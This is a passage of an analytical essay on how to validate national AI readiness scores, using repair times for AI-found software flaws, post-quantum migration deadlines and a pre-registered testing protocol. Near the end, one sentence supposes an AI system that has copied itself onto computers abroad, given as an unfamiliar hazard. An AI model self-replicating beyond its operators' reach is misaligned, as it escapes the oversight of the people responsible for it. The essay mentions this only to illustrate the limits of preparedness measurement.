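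They suggest that the regulator may have left the model unchanged because the law required it to publish every detail, which made changes cumbersome. This is a problem for testing an AI readiness score, because a fair test requires a fixed and public method. The best compromise is probably to keep each edition unchanged during its test and treat the next edition as a new measure that must pass its own test.

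### Software flaws as repeated small shocks

Software flaws that AI systems find are a good source of repeated tests, because each one is a small shock with a date and they have become very common. Models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic benchmark in early 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

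Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives security researchers access to the company's strongest models to find and repair software flaws, and Anthropic keeps a public ledger of some of the results. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by 2 November 2026 the ledger had 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, the people who look after the software. On these figures, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws they knew about.

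That percentage is a poor measure of how well maintainers cope. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that Anthropic's own dashboard counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. By that count, they had fixed about 12%. Many of the reports may also have been too recent to judge. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, shows in its critical analysis *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that 4,613 of the ledger's 7,349 entries appeared in the eight weeks before 2 November. Some reports also needed no fix. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and concluded that 19 didn't describe a vulnerability.

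Time is a better outcome than a running total. For one flaw in one organisation, it could be

time to fix = date the organisation's system is safe − date a fix became available

A country's result for the year could then be the share of its exposed systems that were safe within seven days. Systems that are still unsafe must count as failures, or an organisation could improve the result by never repairing its worst problems.

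Lists of open flaws have the opposite bias, because a flaw disappears from the list as soon as someone fixes it. Zorz (2026) reports in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* that across 1,293 firms, between 86% and 97% of open critical and high-severity flaws were more than 90 days old. The share can be this high even when firms repair most flaws promptly. Suppose a firm has 100 flaws, repairs 95 within a week and forgets the other five. Three months later, all its open flaws are over 90 days old.

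Companies already collect data on repair times. The credit-rating agency Moody's found a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers had used and 107 days for others (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). Attackers are much faster. They start exploiting 71% of the flaws they use within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). A seven-day target for repairs would therefore be demanding but not arbitrary.

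The Glasswing ledger can't supply this outcome. Its entries are for software projects rather than countries, and one project may have maintainers and users in many countries. A maintainer's fix protects a hospital only after the hospital installs it, which the ledger doesn't record. The ledger also leaves out repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products, and it doesn't show whether a repair prevented an attack. Moody's used data from Bitsight, a company that monitors organisations' computer systems. Such data would be more useful if someone published them by country and sector, though a hospital's internal machines are much harder to observe from outside than its website.

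The European Union nearly has both a score and an outcome to compare it with. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gave the member states an average of 71.53 out of 100 in its 2026 index, and no country scored below 40. In a separate ENISA survey, 45% of companies that manage computer systems for others took more than three months to apply critical repairs to critical systems, and 43% had gone a full year without a security assessment. In *EU cyber scores look healthy*, Zorz (2026) infers that a high national score is a poor guide to how fast a supplier makes repairs. That is plausible, but an average score and an EU-wide percentage can't establish it. If ENISA published the survey results by country, anyone could check whether countries with higher scores made faster repairs. With 27 countries, such a check would reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more.

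Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report to a single EU platform any flaws that attackers are actively using. These reports could provide a common starting date for timing repairs, although somebody would still have to record when customers installed them.

### Replacing old encryption by a deadline

Replacing a country's encryption takes years of planning, whereas fixing a flaw usually means installing an update. Switching to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand attacks by quantum computers, would also limit the damage from any weakness that AI systems find in older encryption methods. In 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre asked organisations to identify by 2028 which systems they need to change, to switch the most important ones by 2031 and to finish by 2035.

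With those dates, researchers can measure delays as they did for NASA's spacecraft. The outcome could be the share of important systems in each sector that use the new methods by the deadline. Systems that have switched are fairly easy to count, but the total is not. An organisation that finds only half of its old encryption can report that it has finished while the other half is still in use. To make its figures comparable with another country's, a national agency would have to check a random sample of organisations, using the same rules in hospitals, banks and power companies.

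The switch would test long-term planning more than emergency response. It would also produce only a few results per country in ten years, whereas software flaws produce new ones every week. A score that predicted results from both would be more convincing than one that predicted results from only one of them.

### A protocol for the test

Suppose a research group times surprise exercises in hospitals, power companies and ministries, and turns the results into a readiness score for each country. It could test the score in six steps:

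1. Name the outcome, such as the share of exposed systems that are safe within seven days of a fix, for every critical flaw disclosed in 2028. The rule for which flaws count has to be public beforehand, so that nobody can drop the embarrassing ones later.
2. Publish the scores, the data and the formula by the end of 2027, and leave them alone. Any correction goes into the next edition.
3. State the expected association, for example that a country with ten more points will have five percentage points more of its systems safe in time. The group also has to say how small a difference would count as a failure.
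4. Predict the same outcome from income per head and government effectiveness alone, and measure how much the score improves the prediction.
5. Repeat the comparison among countries with similar incomes, then use the formula from 2028, unchanged, to predict the results for flaws disclosed in 2029.
6. Publish the error for every country, including the worst ones.

The European Banking Authority already does something like the last step. Its *2025 EU-wide stress test results* (2025) compares banks' 2023 projections of misconduct losses with their actual losses, and reports that banks tend to underestimate these losses beyond the first year. An AI index that published a similar comparison would be more credible, even if the errors were large.

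The baseline should include government effectiveness because it was more closely related to pandemic deaths than the whole GHS Index was. After the first year, the baseline should also include the previous year's repair times, since countries that made repairs quickly in 2028 will probably do so again in 2029. A complicated index is of little use for prediction if it predicts no better than last year's repair times.

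The following invented example shows what the fourth step could reveal. Across 100 countries, the share of systems that are safe in time has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Income and government effectiveness together account for 40% of the variation, an R² of 0.40. One readiness score raises this to 0.41 and another raises it to 0.55. The share of the unexplained variation that a score accounts for is

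(R² with the score − R² of the baseline) / (1 − R² of the baseline)

and the typical error of a prediction is 20 × √(1 − R²).

| | Baseline only | With the weak score | With the strong score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Share of unexplained variation that the score accounts for | – | 1.7% | 25% |
| Typical error, in percentage points | 15.5 | 15.4 | 13.4 |
| Countries needed to detect the score's contribution with 80% power | – | About 470 | About 31 |

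The weak score is practically worthless for prediction. Adding a column of random numbers to the regression would raise R² by about 0.006 on average, because extra variables let a regression fit the data more closely. An increase of 0.01 is barely larger, and there are not enough countries in the world to tell whether it is real. Using such a score to predict the 2029 results would help show how weak it is.

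The strong score would be a remarkable success by the standards of this field. A study could detect its contribution with 31 independent countries, or perhaps 100 or more if neighbouring countries resemble one another closely. But the score would reduce the typical error by only about two percentage points. It could support the claim that surprise exercises measure something that income and good government don't, but it couldn't be used to predict with any confidence how a particular country would do.

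The strong score could still just be measuring development, if everything it adds comes from differences between rich and poor countries that income per head doesn't capture. Comparing countries with similar incomes is meant to catch this. A score normally predicts somewhat less well among similar countries, so the group should decide in advance how large a drop it will accept.

### From small shocks to large ones

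A score could pass every step of this protocol and still fail to predict how a country will cope with a disaster, because a system that handles a small shock well may be close to its limit. In another invented example, the technicians of country A can repair 50 flaws a week and those of country B can repair 200. While 40 flaws arrive each week, both countries repair everything on time and look equally ready. If 100 arrive each week, A falls behind by 50 a week. After ten weeks, A has a backlog of 500 and a new flaw has to wait ten weeks for its turn, while B has no backlog.

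Anthropic has run into this problem. By October 2026 its models had found more than 29,000 possible flaws, but its staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of them. The models' ability to find flaws had grown much faster than the staff's ability to check them.

A large shock also takes away help that is available in a small one. A hospital whose computers fail can send patients to a nearby hospital and call its software supplier for help. In a large attack, the nearby hospital may also be closed, and thousands of other customers may be calling the same supplier.

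A new shock can differ from earlier ones in kind as well as size. *An analysis of One Health timeliness metrics across multisectoral public health emergencies* examined 81 outbreaks in Uganda and found that two of the best predictors of a fast response were frequent experience with similar outbreaks and whether the disease was a viral haemorrhagic fever, which officials fear and have prepared for. In Thailand, officials responded in time to 99% of outbreaks of diseases classed as dangerous, but none of the outbreaks in hotels met the full 7-1-7 target. These results suggest that how fast a country responds depends partly on the type of problem. A country that repairs software quickly may not know how to respond to an AI system that has copied itself onto computers abroad.

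Researchers can still collect evidence on how far success carries over to larger problems, and the surge in software flaws during 2026 provides one test. The Moody's figures use data from February 2026, before Microsoft broke its own record for security updates in three consecutive monthly releases. Researchers could rank organisations by repair time before and after the surge. If the fast ones mostly stayed fast, results from ordinary months would deserve more trust. A large change in the order would mean that the earlier repair times were a poor guide to which organisations had spare capacity.

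Researchers could test whether readiness carries over from one kind of problem to another by checking whether countries that repair software quickly also stop AI-assisted fraud quickly, after controlling for income and government effectiveness. A strong association would suggest a general ability to adapt. If there were no association, each hazard would need its own score.

The COVID-19 pandemic could be used to test whether countries that respond well to small, familiar emergencies also respond well to a very large, new one. Researchers could gather countries' response times for ordinary outbreaks and check whether the faster countries had fewer excess deaths from COVID-19, after adjusting for age, income and government effectiveness. They would need dates from before the pandemic, and from many more countries than the five that Bochner and colleagues studied. Even a clear result would come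 from a single pandemic, but it would be the most direct evidence available on this question.

Exercises can go beyond anything that has happened so far, and organisers can make them harder until the response breaks down. An exercise with 100 flaws a week would reveal Country A's limit of 50, but not the risk of exceeding it. Dallari and Gattini (2026) could judge the severity of the European bank tests because economists can estimate the range of likely growth from past data. They found that growth in the scenarios fell within the worst tenth of likely outcomes, except in 2021 and 2023. There is no such data for advanced AI, so an exercise could establish that a country's hospitals would cope with 100 flaws a week but fail to cope with 1,000, but it couldn't establish how likely 1,000 flaws a week would be.
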